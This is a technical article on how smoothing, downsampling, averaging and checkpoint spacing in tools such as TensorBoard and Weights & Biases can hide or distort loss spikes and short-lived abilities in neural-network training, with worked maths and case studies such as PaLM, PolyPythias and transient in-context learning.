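Here the user chooses the standard deviation $b$. Both methods use values from before and after step $t$, while an EMA uses only values up to step $t$.

The current default at Weights & Biases is a fourth method, a time-weighted EMA. An older version of the Weights & Biases documentation lists the plain EMA as the default. The newer method makes the smoothing weight depend on the horizontal distance between neighbouring points:

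$$a_i=\min(\sqrt{p},\,0.999)^{\,V\Delta x_i/R}.$$

Here $p$ is the slider setting, $\Delta x_i$ is the distance from the previous point, $R$ is the range of the horizontal axis and $V$ is a fixed constant. On evenly spaced points this is an ordinary EMA with $\beta=a$, but the same slider setting covers more steps on a longer chart. With a reading at each step, a setting of 0.99 gives $\beta=0.995$ on a chart that spans $V$ steps and $\beta=0.9995$ on one ten times as long. If a caption gives only "smoothing 0.99", readers therefore can't tell how many steps the smoothing covers.

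People may also see a curve smoothed with a setting they didn't choose for that run. TensorBoard has kept the smoothing setting of its Time Series dashboard across page reloads since version 2.6, and that dashboard has been the default since version 2.10.

### Spikes and jumps under an EMA

Suppose that a curve is flat, rises by $h$ for $m$ steps and then drops back. Well after the start of a run, the start-up correction no longer matters. The first high reading lifts the EMA by $(1-\beta)h$, and each further one multiplies the remaining distance to the top by $\beta$. After $m$ steps, the distance is $\beta^m h$, so the smoothed peak is

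$$(1-\beta^m)\,h.$$

A five-step spike keeps 41% of its height at $\beta=0.9$ and 5% at $\beta=0.99$. The smoothed curve peaks on the last step of the spike, then declines by a factor of $\beta$ per step. At $\beta=0.99$, the smoothed spike takes 69 steps to fall to half its peak height. The chart therefore shows a small bump and a slow recovery, even if the network recovered at once.

The same spike looks much taller near the start of a run, when the average contains few values. At $\beta=0.99$, a spike at steps 6 to 10 keeps 51% of its height, ten times as much as it would at step 1,000. A smoothed chart can therefore make early training look less stable than later training even when the raw spikes are equally large.

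If the curve jumps by $h$ and stays there, the EMA shows $(1-\beta^n)h$ after $n$ steps. To show 90% of the jump, it needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln\beta}$$

steps, which is about 22 at $\beta=0.9$ and 229 at $\beta=0.99$. The 10–90% transition width of an instantaneous jump becomes $\ln 9/(-\ln\beta)$, or about 21 and 219 steps. On a chart of 1,000 steps, the heavier setting turns a cliff into a slope across a fifth of the width.

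Smoothing hardly changes a transition that is already wide. With $\beta=0.99$, it delays the 1,758-step logistic curve used earlier by about 99 steps but widens it by only about 1%. An EMA is therefore unlikely to explain why a transition appears to take thousands of steps, unless each plotted point represents many steps.

### Windows and centred kernels

A moving average over $k$ steps reduces a spike lasting $m$ steps to $m/k$ of its original height, as long as the spike is no longer than the window. If $k$ is 100, a five-step spike becomes a bump with 5% of the original height and a flat top 96 steps long. With a backward-looking window, the bump begins when the spike does and ends abruptly when the spike drops out of the window, even though nothing happened in training at that step.

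A curve smoothed with a centred window or a Gaussian kernel starts to rise before the event. If the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 100 steps, the smoothed curve shows 10% of a jump 128 steps before the jump occurs. The curve reaches its midpoint at the correct step, whereas an EMA reaches it late, but Gaussian smoothing can still reverse the apparent order of two events. If a researcher compares a Gaussian-smoothed loss with an unsmoothed measure of a circuit, and both changed at the same step, the loss will seem to have improved first. With an EMA, it will seem to have improved last. The comparison is much safer if both curves have the same smoothing, or none.

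In *Uniform Smoothing Is Better Than Exponential Smoothing*, Redding objects to TensorBoard's reliance on the EMA because it keeps the displayed loss too high while the real loss is falling. An EMA does lag on a steady slope, by $\beta/(1-\beta)$ steps, which is 19 steps for Redding's example of $\beta=0.95$. But a backward-looking uniform average that removes the same amount of independent noise spans $k=(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)=39$ steps and also lags by 19 steps.

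The window does better than the EMA where the curve bends, especially after the steep fall at the start of training, because it drops old values completely. Centring the window also removes its lag on a steady slope, as Redding notes. The EMA preserves short spikes better because it gives the latest readings extra weight. It keeps 23% of a five-step spike, while the 39-step window keeps 13%. Redding's preference for the window makes sense for following slow trends, but less so for finding brief events.

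### When smoothing helps

All of this assumed a curve without noise, which is exactly when nobody needs smoothing. Suppose now that each reading has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of the EMA is

$$(1-\beta)^2\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\beta^{2j}=\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2.$$

Taking the square root, the noise falls to 23% of its size at $\beta=0.9$ and to 7% at $\beta=0.99$. Smoothing makes a temporary shift stand out better if it shrinks the shift less than it shrinks the noise:

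$$1-\beta^m>\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}}.$$

Solving for $m$ gives the break-even length,

$$m>\frac{\ln\!\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}}\right)}{\ln\beta},$$

which is 7.3 steps at $\beta=0.99$. A shift of eight steps or more becomes easier to see, and one of seven steps or fewer becomes harder. For a window, the condition is $m/k>1/\sqrt{k}$, or $m>\sqrt{k}$.

The table compares two EMAs with a backward-looking window of 199 steps, which removes as much noise as the heavier EMA.

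| | EMA, β = 0.9 | EMA, β = 0.99 | Window of 199 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that remains | 23% | 7% | 7% |
| Height kept by a 5-step spike | 41% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Height kept by a 50-step spike | 99% | 39% | 25% |
| Steps to show 90% of a jump | 22 | 229 | 179 |
| Break-even length (steps) | 2.5 | 7.3 | 14.1 |

Smoothing can make a small, sustained change much easier to see. If the loss rises by half the noise's standard deviation for 50 steps, the rise is hard to spot in the raw curve, but at $\beta=0.99$ the smoothed peak is 2.8 times the standard deviation of the remaining noise. For a five-step spike, the same setting lowers the ratio of height to noise by 31%, while $\beta=0.78$, close to the best choice, would double it. The best setting depends on how long the event lasts, so someone who doesn't know this in advance should look at the curve at several settings, including $\beta=0$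 (no smoothing).

The result also depends on the noise being independent from step to step. If neighbouring noise values have a correlation of 0.5, halving with each further step, an EMA with $\beta=0.99$ leaves 12% of the noise instead of 7%, and the break-even length rises to about 13 steps.

An event can also have a good ratio of height to noise and still be too small to see on a chart. On a chart 400 pixels high that covers losses from 3 to 11, a spike of one nat is 50 pixels tall. If it lasts five steps, smoothing with $\beta=0.99$ reduces it to about two pixels, roughly the thickness of the line. Nobody would notice it without zooming in, even though it could still be well above the remaining noise.

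### Waves from lottery numbers

Smoothing can also produce shapes that look like events where there were none. The classic demonstration comes from the Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky, whose 1927 paper appeared in English ten years later. As Slutzky (1937), in *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, describes, he took the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery and added them up ten at a time, moving along by one digit each time. The digits were unrelated, but neighbouring sums shared nine of their ten digits. The correlation between sums $t$ places apart was

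$$\frac{n-t}{n}$$

for a sum of $n=10$ items, which is 0.9 for neighbours and zero for sums ten or more places apart.

The sums formed waves. Slutsky plotted a stretch of them next to an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two looked alike. He then summed the sums in the same way. After he discarded the smallest ripples, the lengths of the resulting half-waves varied about as much, relative to their average, as those of 93 real business cycles from 12 countries (48.6% against 47.0%). Mahon and Davies (2009) recount in *The Meaning of Slutsky* that the British statistician George Udny Yule independently found the same thing in 1927, and it is now called the Slutsky–Yule effect. It applies equally to moving averages, which are moving sums divided by a constant.

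An EMA can also turn the noise in a flat loss into slow swings, which a viewer can easily mistake for a plateau followed by a sudden improvement. Smoothed values $t$ steps apart have a correlation of $\beta^t$, so at $\beta=0.99$ the correlation is still 0.5 after 69 steps. Normally distributed noise crosses its average about every two steps before smoothing and about every 22 steps after it, and some swings last far longer. The smoothed noise has only 7% of the original standard deviation, but the swings fill the chart if the vertical axis is fitted tightly to the smoothed line.

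Smoothing twice makes the illusion more convincing. In Slutsky's first set of sums, successive changes were almost uncorrelated, so small zigzags covered the waves. In the second set, the correlation was 0.85, so a rise tended to continue. Applying an EMA with $\beta=0.9$ twice gives a similar correlation, about 0.8.

A curve can accidentally be smoothed twice if a training library smooths a metric before logging it and the viewer smooths it again. A user of Ray, a library for running programs on many machines, asked about a similar problem in *Did a default smoothing behavior recently get added?* A custom metric was much smoother than it had been three weeks earlier, under slightly different settings, and the user found no new default in the logging code.

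Redding warns that people tend to treat neighbouring smoothed points as independent evidence, and recommends drawing standard errors around a windowed average. For independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error for a window of $k$ values is $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. Error bars help readers judge the height of a bump, but 200 overlapping averages share data and so aren't 200 separate observations. A long run of points above the trend is therefore still weak evidence of a change.

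### What the chart leaves out

Logging can remove detail that no chart setting can recover. If a training program logs the average loss over every 50 steps, a five-step spike within one interval appears in the log at 10% of its height. If the program logs only the current loss at every fiftieth step, the spike has a 10% chance of appearing at full height and is otherwise missing from the log.

Viewing tools then thin out long logs. The source code in TensorFlow's *The TensorBoard Scalars plugin* (2017) sets a default limit of 1,000 values per curve, which TensorBoard picks at random. On a run with 100,000 logged steps, a five-step spike has about a 5% chance of contributing at least one point. Keeping every hundredth step would always catch a 100-step event, while keeping 1,000 random steps misses it 37% of the time. Downloading the curve as a spreadsheet file gives the same reduced list,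 but the original log files contain all the values.

Weights & Biases can also plot a random sample of the points on each line. The sample changes when the user refreshes the page, so a spike can appear on one viewing and vanish on the next. *Point aggregation* gives the sample size as 1,500 points per line, though another Weights & Biases help page gives 1,000.

By default, the company's charts instead use a mode called "full fidelity". It divides the horizontal axis into buckets, finds the minimum and maximum in each, and draws the line through the last value in each bucket. The line alone doesn't preserve spikes, although Weights & Biases presents the mode as a way to do so. The minimum and maximum appear only as an optional shaded band, which is off by default. An earlier version of the Weights & Biases page described buckets with a minimum, a maximum and an average, so the same run may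 once have looked different.

The choice of summary greatly affects what a short event looks like. The table assumes buckets of 100 steps and no noise.

| Drawn for each bucket | Five-step spike of height $h$ | Jump of height $h$ halfway through a bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | $h$ in 5% of cases, otherwise nothing | Full jump between two points |
| Average | $0.05h$, sometimes split over two buckets | One point at $h/2$, then $h$ |
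| Minimum–maximum band | Reaches $h$ | Covers both levels in one bucket |

A minimum–maximum band preserves the height of a spike and locates it to within one or two buckets. It does not show how long the spike lasted, because one extreme reading can produce the same band as fifty. It also does not show the path of a change inside a bucket, only that the change happened somewhere in that interval, as with a change between two checkpoints.

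Noise also limits which spikes the band can show. Among 100 readings with normally distributed noise, the highest is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and a spike has to exceed that to widen the band. The average is much better at showing small, lasting changes. If all 100 readings in a bucket shift by half a standard deviation, the average moves by five times its standard error, while the edge of the band moves by only about as much as it normally varies between buckets. It is therefore worth plotting both the average and the band.

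Neptune, another experiment-tracking tool, shows both on long runs. But Neptune's *Smoothing in charts*, which covers version 3.4.11, explains that the band disappears when the user turns on smoothing. Smoothing therefore removes most of a short spike from the line and also hides the band that would have shown it. At the highest setting, the smoothing window covers half of the points on the chart, so no jump can look sudden.

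Zooming in on a Neptune chart may not show how sharp a jump was, because the smoothing window is a share of the points on display. With the slider halfway, the window covers a quarter of them, so a jump still becomes a ramp about a quarter of the chart wide, as long as the zoomed chart has enough points. The user has to turn the smoothing down to see whether the change was sharper.

### Buckets first or smoothing first

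The order of smoothing and downsampling can matter more than the smoothing weight. At a given $\beta$, an EMA takes the same number of points to reflect a jump, however many training steps separate those points. If a tool smooths 100,000 logged steps at $\beta=0.99$ and then downsamples the result, the curve shows 90% of a jump after 229 steps. If it first reduces the log to 1,000 points, the same EMA takes 229 points, or about 22,900 steps, to show 90% of the jump.

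The effect on a spike is even larger. Suppose a five-step spike falls inside one 100-step bucket. If the tool smooths first and then plots the last value in each bucket, the highest plotted point keeps between 1.9% and 4.9% of the spike's height, depending on how close the spike is to the end of the bucket. If the tool averages each bucket first and then smooths, the average keeps 5% of the height and the EMA keeps 1% of that, leaving 0.05%.

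In most cases, Weights & Biases now applies its plain EMA to the full history before bucketing, which it says is usually more accurate. It still smooths after bucketing when the chart uses random sampling, groups several runs, plots a calculated expression, or has time on the horizontal axis. According to its older documentation, all its smoothing methods ran on sampled data, and the company advised people who needed exact values to download the metrics and smooth them themselves.

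TensorBoard thins curves before smoothing them, which affects comparisons between runs. One user complained in *Discretization and smoothing* (ivanstepanovftw, 2024) that curves thinned to different degrees were smoothed by different amounts. With the 1,000-value limit, a run of 1,000 steps keeps every reading, while a run of 100,000 steps keeps one in a hundred. At the same slider setting, smoothing therefore covers about a hundred times as many steps in the longer run. Two networks that learned something equally abruptly would seem to have learned it at very different speeds.

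As a remedy, ivanstepanovftw proposed a time-weighted EMA, the kind Weights & Biases now uses by default. It corrects for differences in point density within one chart, but it can't restore a spike that thinning has already removed.

Anyone with access to the run can avoid most of these problems by plotting the complete logged history, without smoothing, around the suspected change. The Weights & Biases API returns this history. Weights & Biases charts also show the original data by default, as a faint line behind the smoothed one. That line is useful for checking the effect of smoothing, but on a long run it may also show only one value per bucket.

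### Averaging the weights instead

Researchers sometimes keep an exponential moving average of a network's weights during training. In TensorFlow's code (2021), each update multiplies the stored average by a decay factor and adds the new value times one minus that factor, which is the same formula used to smooth a curve. The averaged weights form a second network with its own abilities and loss. According to TensorFlow's *tf.train.ExponentialMovingAverage*, these averaged weights sometimes give much better evaluation results than the final trained weights.

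Smoothing a loss curve differs from averaging the weights, as a model with a single weight $\theta$ and a loss of $\theta^2/2$ shows. If the weight alternates between $-1$ and $1$ during training, the loss is 0.5 at every step, and the smoothed loss is still 0.5. Averaging the weight over these steps gives a value near 0, where the loss is also near 0. Real networks have more complicated loss surfaces, so an average of two good sets of weights can be worse than either.

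Weight averaging also introduces a delay. If the trained weights jumped to new values and stayed there, the average would cover 90% of the distance after about 2,300 steps with a decay factor of 0.999, and after about 23,000 with 0.9999. Behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so an ability could appear late in the averaged network but still appear abruptly. If a paper plots the original network's training loss next to the averaged network's test scores, a gap of thousands of steps between a change in the loss and a change in the scores may come entirely from the averaging.

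Short disturbances can disappear from the evaluation curve when it is computed from an exponential moving average of the weights. If the trained weights move away for five steps and then return, an average with a decay factor of 0.999 moves by only about 0.5% of that distance. The training loss may therefore spike while the evaluation curve stays flat. The flat curve would be correct, because it measures the averaged network, whose loss did not spike.

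## Loss spikes and short-lived abilities: what real training runs show when the middle is kept

Training logs are the main evidence on loss spikes, because a spike is often over before the next checkpoint. The best-known record is in Google's 2022 report on PaLM. The loss of the largest model, with 540 billion parameters, spiked about 20 times, at irregular intervals and sometimes late in training, while the smaller models had no spikes. Each time, Google's engineers restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches. They also trained on the skipped batches from a different checkpoint and saw no spike, so the text in those batches was not enough to cause one.

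This repair worked, but the finished model never went through the spikes, so nobody knows whether they would have harmed it.

### Counting spikes, and showing that there were none

The Allen Institute for AI introduced a measure of spikes for its OLMo 2 models. Its spike score is the percentage of logged values that lie at least seven standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000. Ordinary noise almost never strays that far. But the score is a poor guide to how long a spike lasted, because the spike's own values soon enter the average. Suppose a noiseless loss jumps to a higher level and stays there, and the standard deviation comes from the same 1,000 values. When a share $p$ of those values is high, the next high value lies

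$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations from the average. This drops below seven once $p$ exceeds 2%, so only the first 21 values count, however high the spike is. A spike of 300 steps adds no more to the score than one of 21.

Most ways of drawing a loss curve remove short spikes, so showing that a run had none is harder than counting them. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the loss did not spike once in 15.5 trillion tokens of training. The report plots the loss at every step, "without smoothing or sub-sampling", as evidence.

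That is the right plot for this claim. With 67 million tokens per batch, the run took about 231,000 steps. If the plot had shown only 1,000 of those steps, chosen at random, a five-step spike would have had a 2% chance of appearing. An exponential moving average with a smoothing weight of 0.99 would have cut the spike to 5% of its height. A clean subsampled or smoothed curve would be weak evidence of a run without spikes, because a run with dozens of short spikes could produce one too.

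When a plot includes every step, each column of pixels in a chart 1,000 pixels wide contains about 231 readings, and the line runs from the lowest to the highest. A single high reading is visible if it rises clearly above the usual noise, which typically peaks at 2.8 standard deviations above the average in 231 readings. The narrow vertical axis also makes spikes easier to see. It covers only 0.7 nats, so a spike of 0.1 nats would take up a seventh of the chart's height.

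The plot leaves out the very beginning of training for clarity, so it cannot support the claim for that period. It also shows little about why the run was so smooth. Moonshot AI credits a method that shrinks certain weights whenever an attention head's scores grow too large. In an earlier, smaller run without this method, the scores quickly passed 1,000, a level that the report associates with loss spikes. In the full run, the method capped the scores at 100 until they began to fall, about 30% of the way through. This makes the explanation plausible, but there was no trillion-parameter run without the method for comparison.

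### Two bad runs out of fifty

The PolyPythias runs include ten seeds for each of five model sizes, so loss spikes can be compared with final results. Van der Wal and colleagues called a run an outlier if its final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size, using four tests on which all the models did better than guessing. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, and these were also the only two with loss spikes. If spikes had occurred in two of the 50 runs at random, the probability of their occurring in this pair would be 1 in 1,225. Even if only the ten runs of the largest model could spike, the probability would be 1 in 45.

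Seed 4 ended up worse than seed 3. The study reports a value for each seed from a regression on its average score. It calls these values coefficients, but they appear to be fitted scores, because they sum to zero across the ten seeds and have almost the same variance as the scores. On this scale, seed 4 is 2.80 standard deviations below the mean, seed 3 is 0.57 below, and the other eight seeds are between 0.29 and 0.49 above. Seed 3 probably looks closer to normal than it was, because seed 4's collapse inflates the standard deviation.

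Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for earlier signs of trouble in the five states they had inferred from each run's weights with a statistical method called a hidden Markov model. The eight healthy runs went through the states in order. Seeds 3 and 4 differed from these runs long before their test scores got worse. They entered the third state too early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and fell back to an earlier state as their accuracy dropped.

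Van der Wal and colleagues counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and used the counts to predict final accuracy. Counts from complete runs explained 99% of the variation in accuracy among the ten largest models. But predictions from partial runs were unreliable until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, or 84% of the way through training, which makes the counts hard to use for forecasting.

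Even the 99% is less impressive than it sounds. Each run's five counts always add up to 154, so only four can vary freely, and four unrelated quantities would on average explain 44% of the variation among ten runs. In the four smaller sizes, which had no outliers, the counts explained 75%, 64%, 41% and 3%, an average of 46%. The method can apparently detect a run that has gone badly wrong, but there is little sign that it can rank runs that trained normally.

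Someone who had only the final checkpoints would have seen two weak seeds out of ten and could easily have blamed ordinary variation between seeds. The logs show loss spikes in those two runs, which suggests a more specific explanation but does not establish the cause. The spikes may have damaged the runs, or an existing problem in the weights may have caused both the spikes and the poor scores.

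### In-context learning that fades

A model can also lose an ability while its training loss keeps falling. In-context learning is the ability to work out a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied this ability in small networks trained to label handwritten characters. Each input contained eight characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, and each class had the same label throughout training. The network could therefore either copy the label from the input or memorize it during training.

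To find out whether the model was learning from context or relying on memorised knowledge, the researchers gave it inputs in which two classes had been randomly relabelled 0 and 1. Memorised labels don't help on these inputs, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. With both seeds, in-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while memorised knowledge slowly improved.

An earlier study with the same setup stopped at 500,000 training steps, before the peak, while Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million. A researcher who saw only the final checkpoint of the short run might conclude that such networks learn to use context, and one who saw only the final checkpoint of the long run might conclude that they memorise. Neither would see that the same network did first one and then the other.

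Deeper networks also lost the ability, with no clear trend across depths. The decline was slower in wider networks and on data with more classes. When the researchers replaced the images with word representations from LLaMA models, the ability was short-lived on all eight datasets they built. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline for as long as they trained, but the decline returned with a stronger penalty. They did not test full language models, and they suggest that natural text has properties that delay the decline.

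A follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), trained a two-layer network and used saved checkpoints to find out what had changed inside it. The network's final strategy relied partly on memory. The network remembered which label belonged to a character and used this knowledge to choose among the labels in the input.

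The researchers then replaced the second layer in every earlier checkpoint with the one from the end of training. In checkpoints after the initial period of learning, this barely changed the network's behavior. The induction heads in that layer had therefore survived the loss of in-context learning. The change was in the first layer, whose heads had stopped attending to the previous token and now attended to the current one. So finding an induction head in a finished model is not enough to show that the model still learns from context in this way.

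The two strategies also helped each other. On data that required in-context learning, the network got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when given the second layer from the ordinary run. In-context learning seems to have appeared early because it could share components with the slower strategy that later replaced it. It became permanent when the input contained the exact image the network had to label, which makes copying easier.

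### A pronoun rule lost in mid-run

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, report a clearer case in ordinary text. They trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web pages for 4,400 steps and tested whether it preferred "she" to "he" after phrases like "Sue cried because". By step 925, it was right on 94% of the test phrases. Its score began to collapse around steps 2,800 to 3,000 and was near zero by step 3,500. On phrases with boys' names, where the answer is "he", the model stayed at 100%.

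The loss curve did not show this. The training text did not change either, so the model did not lose the rule for lack of examples. Li and Sreedhar argue that a competing pattern, the greater frequency of "he" on the web, overtook the rule. They measured how much more probability the model gave to "she" than to "he" after girls' names. In the two runs with a usable measurement, this margin turned negative within 100 steps of the start of the collapse. The same rise and fall occurred with all three random seeds on the full web data, but models trained on simple children's stories, where "she" often follows a girl's name, kept the rule in all nine runs.

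Li and Sreedhar got stronger evidence by editing the stories. When they changed every "she" after a girl's name to "he", all three seeds lost the rule. Adding supporting sentences to the web text did not restore it, even at three times the density that had been enough in the stories. In one run that received all the extra sentences early, the score reached 100% and then collapsed after the sentences stopped. Of the 34 preregistered predictions that Li and Sreedhar could score, 22 were right. The wrong ones included their prediction of where the boundary between surviving and lost rules would fall.

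The same rule also appeared early in every public model they tested, including Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The smaller the Pythia model, the further its score later fell, and the scores of models with 410 million parameters or more did not collapse. The small models had all learned the rule, but someone who saw only their final checkpoints might conclude that it was too hard for them.

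Van der Wal and colleagues found a broader decline in the same suite. Accuracy on their benchmarks fell at some point between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in models with 14 to 160 million parameters, especially the smallest, but not in the 410 million model. They connect the decline with "saturation", an explanation from earlier work that a small model's internal representations have too few dimensions for the output it has to produce. This mechanism differs from a common pattern displacing a rarer one, so the two declines may be unrelated even though both disappear at the same model size.

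Nine of the benchmark checkpoints lie in that range, and the curves show medians over ten seeds, so a single unlucky reading probably doesn't explain the decline. Comparing only the final checkpoints would still have shown larger models doing better, as expected, but not that the small models were behind partly because they had gotten worse during training.

### What would have erased them

The pronoun rule and in-context learning lasted long enough that their durations are easy to estimate. A reasonable estimate for the pronoun rule is from step 925 to step 2,800. In the two-layer network, Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning alongside its replacement from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, or roughly step 94,000 to step 625,000 at 32 sequences per step.

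| | Pronoun rule | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Length in steps | 1,875 | 531,000 |
| Length in doublings of the step count | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Checkpoints inside it on a doubling grid | 1,024; 2,048 | 131,072; 262,144; 524,288 |
| Even spacing above which it can be missed | 1,875 steps | 531,000 steps |

A doubling grid catches both events because they come fairly early and last for more than one doubling. An even grid can miss such events. If someone trained the two-layer network for 50 million steps, the length of the longest 2023 runs, and saved 50 evenly spaced checkpoints, the first one after the start would come at step 1 million. In-context learning would already have faded by then, and all 50 checkpoints would show the network relying on memory.

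Comparing checkpoint spacing in steps can also be misleading when runs have different batch sizes. In the small model, a gap of 1,000 steps covers 66 million tokens, which is narrow enough to show the pronoun rule appearing. In Pythia, the same gap covers 2.1 billion tokens, about seven times the small model's entire training run. The rule may appear at a different token count in Pythia, but a team that saves checkpoints only every few billion tokens could easily miss a similar change at the start of a run.

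Smoothing would have distorted the rise and fall of the pronoun rule without hiding it completely. Suppose accuracy is 0 up to step 900, 0.94 from step 1,000 to step 2,800 and 0 again afterwards, with a reading every 100 steps. An EMA with a smoothing weight of 0.9 and the usual start-up correction would peak at 0.86 and end at 0.15. With a weight of 0.99, it would peak at 0.67 and end at 0.39. The second curve would make it look as if the model had half learned the rule and was slowly forgetting it, when the model had learned it almost perfectly and then lost it completely.

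Raising the weight further changes little, because the corrected average then approaches the plain mean of all readings so far, which would peak at 0.64 and end at 0.41. The bump remains at every smoothing weight, but heavy smoothing hides the fact that the final score was zero.

### Harmless spikes and noisy benchmarks

Two bad runs in PolyPythias are too few to show that loss spikes are usually harmful. In *Musec* (2026), a comparison of training algorithms on small language models, every method had a loss spike near step 400, when the training schedule raised the learning rate by 52%, doubled the batch size and widened the stretch of text the model could attend to. Two of the methods then converged smoothly to similar final losses. A third, Muon, recovered slowly and ended with a much higher loss.

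The runs therefore had very different outcomes, even though their spikes came at the same step and had the same trigger. The spike may not have caused the slow recovery, because Muon was also performing poorly at the high learning rate used in this test. Every run had the spike, so the comparison cannot show whether the successful methods would have done slightly better without it. It does show that a spike alone is a poor predictor of a bad final model.

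Short dips in benchmark scores need even more caution. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. The models were almost certainly not gaining and losing knowledge of science at that rate.

If the scores were normally distributed, this range would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Among 154 checkpoints with the same noise, chance alone would produce about one reading that is a point too low. A researcher who searches a dense suite for short-lived losses of ability will therefore find some, and more with every additional benchmark. Such noise doesn't explain the drop in the pronoun rule score, which was over 90 points and lasted for the rest of the run.

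To compare sources of noise, Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models of this size, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these models also tended to vary a lot between neighbouring checkpoints of one run. The scatter of the last few checkpoints can therefore help identify unreliable benchmarks without training extra models. It is a less certain guide to the size of the noise in the middle of training, when the learning rate is usually higher.

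A different metric can reduce the problem. Heineman and colleagues got a clearer signal on most benchmarks when they replaced the usual score with the probability the model gave to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. They measured clarity by dividing the spread of scores between models by the scatter between checkpoints. This ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. A dip that appears in the pass rate but not in the probability of the correct answers is more likely to be noise.

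They also recommend averaging scores over several checkpoints. When they did this for both small and large models, the small models' ranking on the average of all 30 benchmarks matched the large models' ranking in 71.3% of pairs, up from 68.9%. Averaging makes sense for choosing between two sets of training data, because it reduces the noise from any single checkpoint. But it also makes short-lived changes harder to find, since an average over five checkpoints shrinks a one-checkpoint drop to a fifth of its size. If researchers publish only averaged scores, nobody can use those scores to look for such changes.

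## Averages and single runs: how pooling examples or seeds hides jumps, and how one run per size produces them

Averaging over several checkpoints makes a brief spike or dip look smaller. Averaging over many examples or runs can hide a lasting jump if each example or run jumps at a different step, because the average then rises only a little at each jump.

### Adding up sharp curves

Suppose a test has ten kinds of question in equal numbers, and a network learns each kind along a logistic curve with a transition width of 1,000 steps. The midpoints of these curves come at step 1,000, step 2,000 and so on up to step 10,000. Accuracy on the whole test is then

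$$\bar f(t)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-1000i)/s}},\qquad s=\frac{1000}{2\ln 9}\approx 228.$$

This average rises from 10% at step 1,500 to 90% at step 9,500. That rise takes 8,000 steps, eight times as many as in any single curve, and at its steepest the average is about a ninth as steep as a single curve.

Whether the separate jumps remain visible depends on the distance $d$ between midpoints. Away from its two ends, the average climbs at a rate that varies around its typical value by a share of roughly

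$$\frac{2x}{\sinh x},\qquad x=\frac{2\pi^2 s}{d}.$$

That comes to 20% in this example, which is hard to spot on a plot. With twenty kinds of question and midpoints 500 steps apart, it drops to 0.5%, and the average looks like a straight line. With midpoints 2,000 steps apart, the rate between jumps falls to about a fifth of its typical value, and the plot looks like a staircase.

Real learning times are rarely so regular. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, the width of the average is about

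$$2.56\sqrt{\tau^2+\frac{\pi^2s^2}{3}}.$$

When the individual curves are sharp, the second term hardly matters. The width then measures the spread of the learning times and gives almost no information about how fast each change was.

Averaging over examples can also hide jumps in the loss. If the share of examples that the network has not yet learned at step $t$ is $t^{-1/2}$, the average loss can fall smoothly as $t^{-1/2}$ even though the loss on each example drops instantaneously. Michaud and colleagues' theory of discrete skills relies on summing many sudden drops in this way. But slow improvement on every example could produce the same curve, so a smooth average loss is not evidence for or against hidden jumps.

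Many jumps would also be too small to see in the average loss. If a new skill lowers the loss by 1 nat on 1% of tokens, the average falls by only 0.01 nats. Olsson and colleagues followed the effect of induction heads by comparing losses at particular positions in the text instead of watching the average.

### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that networks go through many sudden changes that the aggregate loss hides. The simplest way to look for them is to record the loss on each example and group examples whose curves have similar shapes. But one example can depend on several skills. To get the tens digit of 358 + 267 right, a network has to add 5 and 6 and carry a 1 from the ones column. If it learns these skills at different times, even the loss on that single digit is a sum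 of two curves.

Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), therefore also splits each example's loss by direction in weight space. All of a network's weights together are the coordinates of one point, and training moves that point. Any move is a sum of smaller moves along directions at right angles to each other. When the weights go from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, the part of the change in loss on example $x$ that comes from direction $b$ is approximately

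$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle.$$

The first factor is how steeply the loss on that example changes along $b$, and the second is how far the network moved in that direction. After a correction for curvature, summing these amounts over training gives a "projected loss" curve for each pair of example and direction. A clustering algorithm then groups the examples whose projected curves move together.

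At each of a series of checkpoints, Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the direction in which the average loss curved most strongly, among those at right angles to the directions already chosen. They discarded directions along which the average projected loss rose over training, since these probably reflect back-and-forth movement rather than learning. For each remaining direction, they also left out the examples whose loss rose along it, nearly half of the total.

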